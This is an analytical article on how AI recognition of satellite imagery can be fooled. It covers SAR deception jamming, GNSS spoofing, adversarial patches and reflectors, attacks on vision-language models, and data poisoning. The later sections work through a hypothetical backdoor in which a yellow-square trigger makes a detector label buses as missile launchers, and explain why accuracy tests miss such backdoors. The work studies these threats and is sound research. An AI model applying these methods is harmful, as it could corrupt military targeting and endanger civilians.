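Very strong interference can also overload, or saturate, the receiver, which then distorts the true echo along with the jamming. The simple processing-gain calculation then no longer holds. *Precise Representation Model of SAR Saturated Interference* (2025) calls such saturation "not uncommon" and cites a report of it on the radar satellite LT-1.

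### Forged echoes

Noise jamming can hide a missile launcher from a radar satellite, but creating a false one requires deception jamming, which is spoofing aimed at a radar. The attacker's equipment records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which the satellite's processor turns into an image of an object that doesn't exist.

A forged echo needs very little power because it has the same form as a real echo, so the processing strengthens it just as much. In the example, noise would need an effective power of about 12,000 watts to match the truck, while a forged truck would need only 0.0024 watts, the same as the real one. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) simulated deception with a jamming-to-signal ratio of −0.10 dB, so the false and true signals were almost equally strong. The simulated radar was on an aircraft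 at 2,000 metres, but the same principle applies in orbit.

Real echoes change from pulse to pulse as the satellite flies past, and forged echoes have to change in the same way. To calculate those changes, the deceiver must know the radar's frequency, pulse length and pulse rate, something about its antenna, and the satellite's position and speed. If the deceiver's estimate of the satellite's position is wrong, the false object appears in the wrong place or looks blurred. Many orbits are public, and a sensitive receiver can measure the pulses. However, a radar can vary its pulses, and the one in the example observes each point for only half a second.

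Timing also limits spoofing. The deceiver can send a copied pulse only after the original arrives, so the false object appears farther from the satellite than the deceiver's transmitter is. To make it appear nearer, the deceiver has to predict the next pulse, which fails if the radar changes that pulse.

Faking a whole scene in a radar image takes much more computation than faking a single truck. In *A large scene deceptive jamming method for space-borne SAR*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues calculated in advance the part of the signal that stays the same from pulse to pulse, so that only the changing part has to be generated in real time. This makes false scenes more practical, but the attacker still needs accurate information about the radar.

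The false object also has to look natural. A real truck blocks the radar's view of the ground behind it and leaves a dark shadow. A transmitter can easily add brightness to an image but can't easily remove the echo from real ground, so a forged truck may lack a shadow. An analyst might not notice, because people generally find SAR images harder to interpret than optical ones, according to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on SAR recognition.

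Using several receivers makes deception harder. In *A deceptive jamming technique against bistatic synthetic aperture radar*, Zefi considers a radar whose transmitter and receivers are in different places. To put a false object in the same position in every image, the jammer has to estimate where all the receivers are and then apply a different delay for each. Similarly, a deceiver who had fooled one company's satellite would need a new forgery for another company's, because that satellite would have different pulses and a different orbit.

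### Stripes over war zones

Interference in SAR images is common, and much of it is accidental. In *Spaceborne synthetic aperture radar and noise jamming*, Dumper, Cooper and colleagues (1997) pointed to the marks that land-based radars had left on early images from the JERS satellite system. Janes published a screenshot from July 2021 that shows the Swedish navy's coastal radars appearing in images from Sentinel-1, the European Space Agency's radar satellites. A pulse from one radar satellite can also appear as bright strips in another's images, according to *RFI Removal from SAR Imagery via Sparse Parametric Estimation of LFM Interferences* (2025).

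In wartime, interference in radar images is easy to mistake for an attack. In November 2023, it spoiled Sentinel-1 images of Sevastopol, the Russian-occupied port in Crimea. On the evening of 24 November it covered the whole city and hid the ships in the harbour. Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* described the interference as jamming but said the satellite might not have been the main target. Satim, a company that analyses radar images, said satellites using other frequencies did not seem to be affected.

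ESA's managers for Sentinel-1 told the trade magazine Armada International that ground radars often contaminate the satellite's data, particularly during conflicts, and that they did not consider this deliberate. The magazine's article *Deliberate Interference?* identifies the most likely source as the surveillance radar of Russia's S-400 anti-aircraft system, which works in the same C band as Sentinel-1. The magazine knew of no Russian ground-based jammer for those frequencies.

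The interference seems more likely to have been accidental than deliberate. Ukraine was buying images from ICEYE, whose satellites use the higher X band, so a C-band jammer would have been a poor way to hide the harbour from Ukraine. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a jammer may have been switched off when the X-band satellites passed.

Either way, the interference was obvious to an analyst. Armada describes a typical mark on Sentinel-1's images as a stripe 250 kilometres long and five kilometres wide, at right angles to the satellite's path. The stripe hides whatever is under it.

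A stripe in a SAR image doesn't show whether the interference was deliberate. *Появились фото со спутников НАТО, ослепленных российскими средствами РЭБ* ("Photos have appeared from NATO satellites blinded by Russian electronic warfare"), an article by Тихонов (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, presented striped SAR images as proof that Russia had hidden parts of its territory from NATO spy satellites. The article credits its picture to a NASA website and offers no evidence that would rule out ordinary radars as the source of the stripes.

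Armed forces deliberately interfere with reconnaissance satellites. Gray (2026), in *Royal Air Force Secretly Jamming Adversary Satellites Over Past Year*, relays a BBC report that Britain has used a ground-based system against satellites that watch its nuclear submarines and other military assets. Those satellites' sensors include SAR, but Gray doesn't say whether the system disturbs the radars or the satellites' links, or how it affects their images.

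No public experiment seems to have measured how well automatic detectors cope with jammed SAR images, so predictions of their behaviour are partly guesswork. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) divides automatic recognition into detection and discrimination, which pick out small regions that may contain a target, and recognition, which decides what the target is. A bright stripe from jamming could create many false candidates at the detection step or hide a real one. Since each region includes some background, interference beside a vehicle might also change its label.

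Stripes seem more likely to make a detector miss real targets than to create convincing false ones, because a stripe doesn't look much like a tank. Researchers could check this cheaply by running existing detectors on striped Sentinel-1 images, which are free. Deception jamming is more worrying because a successful forgery would look like the targets the detector was trained to find.

### The right object in the wrong place

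Software can identify a missile launcher correctly but report it in the wrong place. To assign coordinates to a pixel, the software needs the satellite's position, the time the image was recorded and, for a camera, the direction it was pointing. Militarnyi's *Jamming that even satellites can hear* (2026) explains that most modern satellites get their position and time from a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, similar to a phone's but far more precise. Spoofing that receiver can make the coordinates wrong even when the image is sharp and the labels are correct.

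A satellite in low orbit passes over the ground at about seven kilometres a second. A clock error of one millisecond therefore shifts a point's coordinates about 7 metres along the track, which may leave them on the same building, but an error of 20 milliseconds shifts them about 140 metres. An error in the satellite's position shifts the coordinates by roughly the size of that error.

Small pointing errors also matter for a camera. From 500 kilometres directly overhead, an error of one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree, or 0.00029 radians) shifts a point's calculated location by about 145 metres, and by more if the camera is looking at an angle. But satellites usually measure their orientation with cameras that track stars, which a false radio signal can't fool. A pointing error is therefore more likely to come from a fault or an intruder in the software than from GNSS spoofing. SAR depends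 less on exact pointing because it locates a point from the delay and frequency shift of its echoes.

A shift of 145 metres could make a launcher at a barracks appear to be at the flats across the road. Every landmark in the image shifts along with the launcher, so an analyst or a program that compares the image with a good map can notice the error and correct it. At sea or in open desert, there may be no landmarks to compare. A satellite that sends down only labels and coordinates would have to make the comparison on board.

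Jamming the receiver is less dangerous than spoofing it, because the satellite can detect the loss of signal. It can then predict its position from its orbit for a while, though the error grows over time. An ESA study of receivers in space likewise distinguishes jamming, which denies service, from spoofing, which misdirects the receiver.

### Receivers in orbit and on the ground

A navigation receiver in orbit is hundreds of kilometres from any jammer on the ground, while a receiver on a truck may be ten kilometres from one. If nothing blocks the signal, jamming is about 3,000 times stronger at ten kilometres than at 550. The satellite's antenna also points up towards the navigation satellites, and the spacecraft's body shields it from below. But a satellite 700 kilometres up has a line of sight to jammers thousands of kilometres away, whereas hills and the horizon protect many receivers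 on the ground.

Interference can reach satellites in orbit. In *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring*, Murrian, Narula and colleagues (2020) observed a powerful source in Syria that had been active since 2017. More recently, the experimental satellite Pulsar-0 met heavy interference over Europe and the Middle East at an altitude of about 500 kilometres, according to Pultarova (2026) in *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'*. A jammer's signal can also reveal its location. In January 2026, two satellites located a jammer near Shiraz, Iran, to within a few kilometres, according to GPS World's *Converging on the jammer*.

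Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark studied five years of data from satellites orbiting at 400 to 1,336 kilometres. They counted a receiver as jammed when its signal fell by about half relative to the noise. Militarnyi reports that nearly all the satellites encountered interference in a zone centred near the border between Russia and Ukraine, and that the researchers estimated the source's effective power at about 383 kilowatts. The interference was weaker directly above the source, where the spacecraft shielded its antenna, and it barely affected a receiver at 1,336 kilometres.

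That is probably not enough to make a well-designed satellite lose its position. In *Navigating the Noise*, Bandagadde Umesha, Kraus and colleagues simulated a receiver on a German research satellite at 550 kilometres. A jammer with an effective power of 3.5 megawatts, about nine times the Danish estimate, weakened the navigation signal relative to the noise by 25 dB, or roughly 300-fold, which could make an ordinary receiver lose track of it. When the team gave the receiver a prediction of the satellite's motion, it still found its position to within decimetres. The simulation covered one satellite on one pass and did not yet account for the atmosphere and other sources of error.

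The shielding works only against jammers below the satellite. Humphreys (2026), in *Chasing Lightning*, traced scores of interference bursts over Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019 to Russian early-warning satellites in Molniya orbits, long ellipses that carry them far above most observation satellites. A transmitter that high could reach an observation satellite's upward-facing antenna directly, but Humphreys used ground receivers, so his results don't show what the bursts did to satellites.

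All of these studies concern interference that weakens or blocks a signal, and none shows that a satellite has accepted a false position. Spoofing a satellite from the ground is harder than jamming it, because the false signals have to get past the shielding and stay consistent while the receiver moves at more than seven kilometres a second.

Receivers on the ground are easier to mislead. In November 2023, ships in Sevastopol harbour began broadcasting that they were at the city's airport, about eight kilometres to the north. An attacker would have to shift a satellite's clock by more than a second to produce the same error. Naval News attributes the false positions to jamming, but so many clustered in one place look more like spoofing, since noise alone would normally leave a receiver with no position at all.

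In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a UNIDIR study, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) also blur the distinction between jamming and spoofing. In their hypothetical case, jamming disrupts a reconnaissance drone's navigation, its route-planning software receives false coordinates and times, and it crashes. Producing that false data would usually require spoofing. The drone doesn't misidentify anything, so the case illustrates the danger of relying on navigation signals more than that of AI recognition. But a drone that has its own position wrong could also fly to the wrong building, even if the satellite supplied the right coordinates. An attacker who wants that result would probably find the drone's receiver an easier target than the satellite's.

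## Can the recognition model be fooled by what it sees?

An attacker with no access to a satellite's computers and no radio transmitter can still change what is on the ground. Armies have long used nets, paint and inflatable tanks to mislead people who study aerial photographs. Machine learning adds another way to deceive, because a recognition model can react strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person.

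Most research on such patterns tests whether they can hide an object, usually a vehicle. A strike on civilians would follow more directly from the opposite error, in which the model labels a school bus or a warehouse as a military object, but there is much less evidence that the patterns can cause this.

### From pixels to labelled boxes

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A detector multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using weights learned from training images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects.

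YOLOv3, the detector attacked by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, is typical. It divides the image into cells at three scales and proposes three boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and a probability for each class of object. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold, in this case 0.5. Where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score. *ColorFD* (2026), a study of attacks on such detectors, writes the output as

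D(x) = {(b₁, p₁), …, (b_T, p_T)}

where x is the image, T is the number of detections, b is a box and p is its set of class probabilities.

Because of the threshold, the model lists a car that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49. To hide a car, an attacker only has to push the scores of the boxes around it below the threshold. Making the model report a missile launcher that isn't there is harder, because a box at an empty spot needs a high score, a plausible size and the right class.

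An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the usual formal version, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The limit ε keeps the change small. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer and minimises the loss for that answer instead.

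Engineers train a model by calculating how the loss depends on each weight, then adjusting the weights. The attacker finds δ in much the same way, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in many small steps, based on how the loss depends on each pixel value. In *GeoThreat*, a study of models that describe overhead images in words, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 300 steps per image and set ε to 16/255, about 6% of the brightness scale.

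Such small changes can fool a model because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Fu and colleagues used, has 150,528 values. Suppose a model calculated a score by adding up a thousandth of each value. Shifting every value by 0.06 in the most harmful direction would change the score by about nine points, while random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real models are more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

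An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area, so that someone could print it and stick it on a roof.

### Changing the data or changing the ground

A digital attack requires access to the image data somewhere between the sensor and the model. A physical attack changes the scene, for example with a printed pattern, and requires no access to the satellite, its links or the data centre. However, the pattern must still fool the model after printing, sunlight, distance and the camera have altered how it looks, and the attacker usually can't check whether it worked.

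Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, doubt that digital attacks matter much in practice. They argue that an intruder who can edit the images could probably do something more destructive. They make one exception, for cases where one service collects the images, another analyses them, and the intruder alters them in transit. Commercial satellite images often pass from one service to another in this way.

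An analyst can also catch an invisible digital change by opening the picture, which still shows an ordinary bus whatever the label says. An intruder who can replace whole images, as the Thales team did on OPS-SAT, could avoid this by inserting a picture of a missile launcher. Invisible changes are most useful to an attacker when the satellite sends down only labels and coordinates.

### Printed patterns filmed from above

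Du and colleagues ran one of the first physical tests from above. They photographed a side street from a building's tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Software searched for patterns that lowered the detector's scores in these photographs, randomly varying each pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast to imitate imperfect printing and placement.

The team knew everything about the detector, including its weights, and printed two designs on coated paper. One was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the roof of a car. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground so that a driver could park between them.

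With a pattern on its roof, a white car in the shade on the side street kept on average 20% of its normal score, while a white car in the sunny car park kept 75%. If the normal score is 0.9, the first car drops to 0.18 and disappears from the list, but the second drops to about 0.67 and stays on it. The paper gives the range of reductions as 25% to 85%, although the largest in its table is 80%. The ground strips worked better than the roof sheets in digital tests on the side street but worse when the team printed them.

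It is hard to tell how much of this effect came from the design of the patterns. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 29% on the side street and 51% in the car park, while the optimised patterns lowered them by 71% and 88%. The team filmed only optimised patterns, so part of the physical effect may have come from covering the roof with something unusual.

Hartnett and colleagues had much less success. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches on the Jeep and along its route, then ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on 22 video sequences. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

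The same patches had worked digitally. The team measured accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places. For the version trained on aerial photographs of cars, the larger patch reduced the score from 0.45 to 0.00, while an untrained patch of the same size reduced it to 0.27. Printing hadn't ruined the patches either, since the detector reported objects that weren't there when the team photographed the printed patches up close with a phone.

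Hartnett and colleagues suspect that size was the main problem. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, equivalent to a square 48 metres across on the ground. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, about one-fortieth as wide. In one digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Du and colleagues varied the size of all their patterns during the search and designed them on photographs of the same places from the same heights. Hartnett and colleagues varied the size of only one patch and designed their patches on existing image collections that differed from the desert footage. Du's team tested close to ideal conditions for an attacker, while Hartnett's test was closer to what an attacker would face, although Hartnett's team had little computing power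 and judged some results by eye.

The team ran all four models on the desert footage, including the ones it had used to design the patches, and the patches still failed. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated, which seems right for small patches on vehicles, at least with the methods they tried.

### A car nine pixels long

Satellites make the problem of size much worse. The table shows how large a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car and the printed patterns from Du and colleagues would appear at three resolutions.

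| Ground covered by one pixel | Car | Roof sheet | Width of a ground strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cm | 36 × 14.4 pixels (518 in all) | 9.5 × 6.7 pixels (64) | 1.6 pixels |
| 30 cm | 15 × 6 pixels (90) | 4 × 2.8 pixels (11) | 0.7 pixels |
| 50 cm | 9 × 3.6 pixels (32) | 2.4 × 1.7 pixels (4) | 0.4 pixels |

A pixel records the average light from its patch of ground, so details smaller than the pixel blend into one colour. The digital design for the roof sheet has 32,000 pixels. A satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels would show the sheet in about four, and most of those would also include some of the surrounding car.

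Haze adds to the difficulty by weakening contrast, and so does a view from one side, which shows less of the roof and more of the doors. When Du and colleagues added simulated snow, rain and fog to their digital tests, the roof pattern's effect in the car park fell from 88% to 77%. Patterns developed with weather included in the search were less effective than those developed without it, even in bad weather.

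An attacker can alter more pixels in the image by covering the whole vehicle with a pattern. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, using computer-generated images with 12.5-centimetre pixels. They designed the patterns with one image generator and tested them again with a more realistic one. Their success rate was the share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors now missed, minus any newly detected vehicles.

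Unrestricted patterns hid 96% of the vehicles in the first test and 70% in the second. The team then limited the patterns to what a person could apply with cheap stickers: squares about 15 centimetres wide, in five fixed colours, with the windows left uncovered. Success rates fell to 13% and 45%. Oddly, the restricted patterns did better in the second test, which used more realistic images. The detectors may have been less reliable on those images, because the success rate of random patterns also rose, from at most 4% to as much as 20%.

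Changing the car's shape worked better, with a success rate of 79% in the more realistic images. But this required attachments of up to 40% of the car's width, which would make the car expensive to build and awkward to drive.

Researchers are still working on patterns that people could print. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), for example, accounts for the measured range of colours that inks can produce. Physical tests still take place far below orbit. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) again used printed patterns on and around cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres. No one seems to have published a test in which a satellite photographed an adversarial pattern on a vehicle.

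A pattern that hides a vehicle from a recognition model may itself be easy to detect. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) first trained a detector to find ten patches from earlier research, digitally placed on satellite images. It achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means that it found every patch and raised no false alarms. He then made 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs. On average, they reduced the vehicle detector's score from 0.55 to 0.38, but a patch detector scored 0.68 at finding the patches, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score without them.

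Two black-and-white patches were exceptions, with patch-detection scores of only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten thinks this is largely because the detector was trained on ten coloured patches. A detector therefore needs to be trained on the kind of patches an attacker will use.

### Clear ground that counts as cloud

Pixel size is much less of a limit for patterns on large surfaces. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a flat roof of 50 by 50 metres fills 10,000 pixels.

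Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, studied a much larger pattern. They built a cloud filter of the type designed for Phi-Sat-1. The filter labels each scene as a whole, either cloudy or not cloudy, and the satellite transmits only those labelled not cloudy.

The filter used three of the 13 bands of light in its training images. To find patterns someone could physically make, the researchers measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light, then searched for mixtures that would make the filter detect cloud. They tested the patterns by digitally inserting them into clear scenes that the filter had labelled correctly. They assumed that an attacker would have full knowledge of the filter, which was fairly realistic because its designers had published the details.

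With a pattern made from these paint mixtures, the filter still labelled only 12% of 400 test scenes as clear. The figure rose to 37% when the researchers also made the pattern resemble a desert in visible light and favoured colours close to existing paints. Camouflage weakened the attack, but the filter still discarded most of the clear scenes.

The pattern was 100 pixels wide and each pixel covered 20 metres, so an attacker would have to paint a square two kilometres wide. The researchers note that airports and solar farms can be larger, but they couldn't afford to build the pattern themselves. Smaller patterns worked less well. With six one-kilometre-wide squares spread across the scene, the filter still labelled 72% of scenes correctly. The attack largely failed against a filter that used all 13 bands, which labelled 96% of scenes correctly even with the full-sized pattern.

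This attack could hide a base or a troop movement from one satellite, but it can't add a false target. Another satellite with a different filter might still transmit the image.

### Reflectors beside a radar target

SAR doesn't record colour, so a printed colour pattern would not work against it. Most proposals instead use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles. A reflector sends a radar pulse back towards its source and appears as a bright spot in the image. Unlike deception jamming, it needs no transmitter.

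*SAIPAS* simulated such reflectors on and around ten kinds of vehicle, mostly Soviet-designed military ones. The radar images came from MSTAR, an American military collection from the 1990s. The recognition model correctly identified 99.6% of the test images before the attack. Four reflectors, each 30 centimetres on a side, caused errors in 69.1% of the images it had identified correctly. The figure was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight.

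Four reflectors placed at random fooled the model only 7.4% of the time, so extra bright spots alone don't explain the effect. The attacker had to work out the reflectors' positions and angles using the model, or one that behaved similarly. One arrangement designed for the original model fooled another model 76.9% of the time, but arrangements designed for most of the other models were much less effective when used against a different model.

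In earlier simulations, the attacker had to know the radar's viewing direction. *SAIPAS* dropped this requirement by optimising the reflectors over many directions at once. But the simulated radar was only about five kilometres away, and the MSTAR images don't record absolute brightness, so the researchers had to choose how bright the reflectors would appear. They also note that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on SAR recognition.

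*SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that some SAR recognition models rely more on the background of an image than on the vehicle. Such a model may appear robust when someone alters the vehicle, but only because it uses little information from the vehicle. Its labels could still change if the background changes.

*SRAW-Attack* also found that, because SAR images contain relatively little information, changes that fool the model tend to be stronger and easier to see, though an analyst may still overlook them.

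### Newer models

The vision-language models that now run on some satellites are vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which tries to replace the entire description of a scene. Fu and colleagues took 500 pairs of overhead images showing different types of land cover and altered one image in each pair so that a model would describe it as if it were the other. They designed the changes on five versions of CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, and relied on the same changes to fool the models they attacked, without using those models' inner workings.

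An attack counted as successful if the two descriptions had a similarity score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, succeeded 50% of the time with altered images from one collection and 71% with images from another. The best earlier method in the comparison had success rates of 30% and 39%. Attacks on GeoChat and TeoChat, two models specialised in overhead images, succeeded 71% to 75% of the time.

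These are strong results for an attack without inside knowledge. However, all the changes were digital, so an attacker would still need access to the images. Descriptions with a similarity score just above 0.5 can also still differ substantially. The seven models in the study did not include Gemma 3, which NASA and Loft Orbital ran in orbit. The two commercial models date from 2025.

When software compares two images of the same place, an attacker can tamper with either or both. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), earlier work had shown that altering just one image can disrupt the comparison. If the software reports a change that didn't happen, it might lead an analyst to look more closely at the site, which would also give the analyst a chance to spot the error.

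Less is known about geospatial foundation models, which engineers train on large amounts of satellite data and then adapt to particular tasks. *SHRUG-FM* (2025) reports that these models are often unreliable in environments that were rare in their training data. *RemoteShield* (2026) found that vision-language models for overhead images were similarly fragile under realistic disturbances. Neither result involved an attacker, and published attempts to fool geospatial foundation models are hard to find.

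### Hiding a target and inventing one

In physical tests, researchers have lowered a detector's scores for real cars viewed from tens of metres up. They have made detectors report false objects only in digital tests, simulations and close-up photographs. No published experiment seems to have made a model classify a civilian object in a satellite image as military by changing something on the ground.

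There is little evidence on whether an attacker can make a model report a false target of their choice, partly because few have tried. *ColorFD* counts an attack as successful when the detector no longer reports the object under its correct class, whether the aircraft disappears or gets another label. The success rate alone therefore can't show whether an attacker could choose the new label. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues subtract new detections from their success rate, because someone hiding a vehicle doesn't want them. In 2022, Van Etten left it to later work to test whether a pattern in an empty field could make a model report a full car park.

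The digital patches in Hartnett and colleagues' study made the detector report many false objects inside the patch and sometimes miss real ones outside it. Someone could in principle paint the 48-metre version on a large roof, where a satellite could resolve the pattern. But the team designed the patches to cause errors in general and didn't try to make the detector report a chosen military vehicle. An analyst might also take a painted square full of overlapping detections for a software fault.

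Radar studies show similar disruption. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) found that its attack could lower a detector's confidence, make targets vanish or produce many false alarms. The false alarms could overwhelm an analyst, but that is a different problem from one convincing false detection of a launcher beside a hospital.

The *SAIPAS* simulation comes closer to a dangerous relabelling. One of its ten vehicles is a bulldozer, the D7, and the other nine are military. The recognition model has to choose one of the ten labels, so any error on the bulldozer labels it as a military vehicle. But the attack didn't aim for a particular wrong label, and the 69.1% is an average over all ten vehicles. For most of them, an error would only mislabel one military vehicle as another, such as a tank as a troop carrier.

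Fu and colleagues chose the false answer in advance, as an attacker would need to do to provoke a strike. They showed that controlling a model's answer is possible with digital images of whole scenes, but not that someone could make a model label one particular bus as a missile launcher while describing the rest of the street correctly.

Hiding objects from the software can also endanger civilians. Suppose a military planner relies on software to count parked cars as a way to judge whether a building is occupied. If an intruder digitally hides the cars, the building may look empty. The target would be real, but the planner would underestimate how many people a strike might kill.

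An attacker who wants to fake a target on the ground could use a decoy, which is simpler than an adversarial patch. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap, low-tech decoys already exist, and argue that a patch would be of most interest if it worked better than these. An inflatable missile launcher next to a block of flats could mislead both the model and an analyst who checks the picture, while a patch that only makes the model report a launcher would still look like a patch to the analyst.

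## Can the AI model itself be altered?

A recognition model is stored as a file of weights. An attacker could corrupt the images the model learns from, tamper with a base model that the operator downloads, replace the file before or after its upload to the satellite, or interfere with later updates. Someone who can influence the training can choose a pattern and train the model to respond to it, whereas an adversarial pattern has to exploit weaknesses that the model already has.

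### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes an early and simple method, in which researchers stamped a small patch onto some training images and gave those images a false label. The trained model then usually applied that label to images with the patch and stayed accurate on normal images.

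Suppose a company trains a detector on 20,000 satellite images to find buses, lorries and missile launchers. An attacker works for the contractor that labels the images. In 200 of them, the attacker digitally adds a plain yellow square five metres wide beside a bus and labels the bus as a missile launcher.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. To reduce the loss, the model has to label buses as missile launchers in the 200 altered images and as buses in the normal ones. It therefore learns to label a bus correctly unless there is a yellow square beside it. If someone later lays a yellow tarpaulin next to a real bus, the detector reports a missile launcher there.

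The example is invented, but researchers have planted similar backdoors in detectors for ordinary photographs. *BadDet* (2022) describes four kinds, in which a trigger makes a false object appear, changes the label of one nearby object (as in the example), changes every label in the image, or makes an object vanish. Triggers can be everyday things, such as a T-shirt in *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) or a person holding an umbrella overhead in *CIS-BA* (2025). In *CIS-BA*, the attack's success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training images were poisoned, and normal detection stayed stable.

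The main problem with printed patterns is that a satellite's pixels blur their fine detail. A backdoor could avoid this because its trigger can be a single plain colour. At 50 centimetres per pixel, the yellow square would fill ten by ten pixels. The attacker also chooses the false label in advance. No one seems to have published a test in which a satellite photographed a physical trigger, so this advantage is still conjecture. An analyst who opened the picture would still see a bus, whatever label the model gave it.

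Researchers have planted backdoors in models that analyze overhead images, but with digital triggers. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes early attacks on a model that sorts scenes by land use. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) used triggers that people can't see, but poisoned 30% of the training data, which is probably more than a saboteur could poison unnoticed. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed for detectors that work on overhead images. It can change the class the detector assigns to an object, or shift the box around the object so that the detector reports it in the wrong place.

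Poisoning may be harder than these results suggest. *BadDet+* (2026) found that poisoned data alone does not reliably plant strong, consistent backdoors in detectors. Adding more poisoned images raised the success rate only modestly and made the detector much worse on normal images, which could give the attack away. Success also depended heavily on the trigger's apparent size, though this may matter less from orbit, where the distance to the ground hardly changes. The backdoors became reliable when the attack also altered the loss that training minimises. Altering the loss requires control of the training program, so an intruder at the company that trains the model is more dangerous than one at the labelling contractor.

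In the yellow-square example, an inspector checking the labels might notice 200 buses marked as launchers. But *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) planted backdoors without any false labels. These backdoors made the model miss real objects or detect ones that weren't there.

### A base model from somebody else

Few teams train a large model from scratch. They usually start from a base model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own images. An attacker who publishes a corrupted base model, or alters the copy a team downloads, could affect every model built on it.

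This matters more now that geospatial foundation models, which are base models of this kind, have reached orbit. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, ran one aboard the International Space Station. They trained a 73-megabyte model to imitate the output of Prithvi, a 1.2-gigabyte model for satellite images. The station's camera had a fault, so the team uploaded images for the smaller model to analyse. One base model can support cloud detection, flood mapping and other tasks, each with its own small "head", a final set of layers that turns the base model's output into an answer.

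An operator can therefore add a task by uploading only a new head, but all the tasks depend on the same base. The team measured accuracy and computing demands, but not resistance to sabotage. It is an open question whether a backdoor in the large model would survive the shrinking.

Experiments with other models suggest that backdoors can survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted them in base models for robots, fine-tuned the models on clean data as an unsuspecting user would, and tested them in simulations and on a real robot arm. *SSL-OTA* (2024) combined a backdoor in a pretrained image model with poisoned fine-tuning data to attack a detector more effectively than the poisoned data alone. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning itself activates, so it could go undetected when the base model is tested before fine-tuning.

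Fine-tuning is hard to avoid because a new satellite's images differ from the training data. Without it, the shrunken model correctly classified only 39.8% of cloud images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite. After Du and colleagues retrained the model's head on labelled Kanyini images, the model classified 97.2% correctly. Every new sensor therefore gives an attacker another chance to poison the fine-tuning data.

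### What an accuracy test measures

A planted backdoor is hard to spot in testing because an accuracy test measures average performance on the test images, and these rarely contain the trigger. The result is

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × A + q × B

where q is the share of test images that contain the trigger, A is the accuracy on normal images, and B is the accuracy on images with the trigger. Suppose the bus detector is right on 95% of 2,000 test images. If none of them contains a yellow square, q is zero, and the detector scores 95% with or without the backdoor. If one image does contain a square and the detector gets it wrong, the score falls only to about 94.95%.

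Chance can make a bigger difference than that. Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Space*, trained three cloud detectors on the same images, starting from different random weights. On the test images, their accuracies were 89.9%, 88.9% and 87.8%.

A backdoored model may score higher than a clean one. In *Dangerous Cloaking*, the poisoned detectors did at least as well as the clean ones on normal images in every case, because the extra training that planted the backdoor also included normal images. The test set can also be corrupt. If the company in the example sets aside some of the contractor's images for testing, a few will show a bus beside a yellow square and be labelled "missile launcher", so the test will count "missile launcher" as the correct answer.

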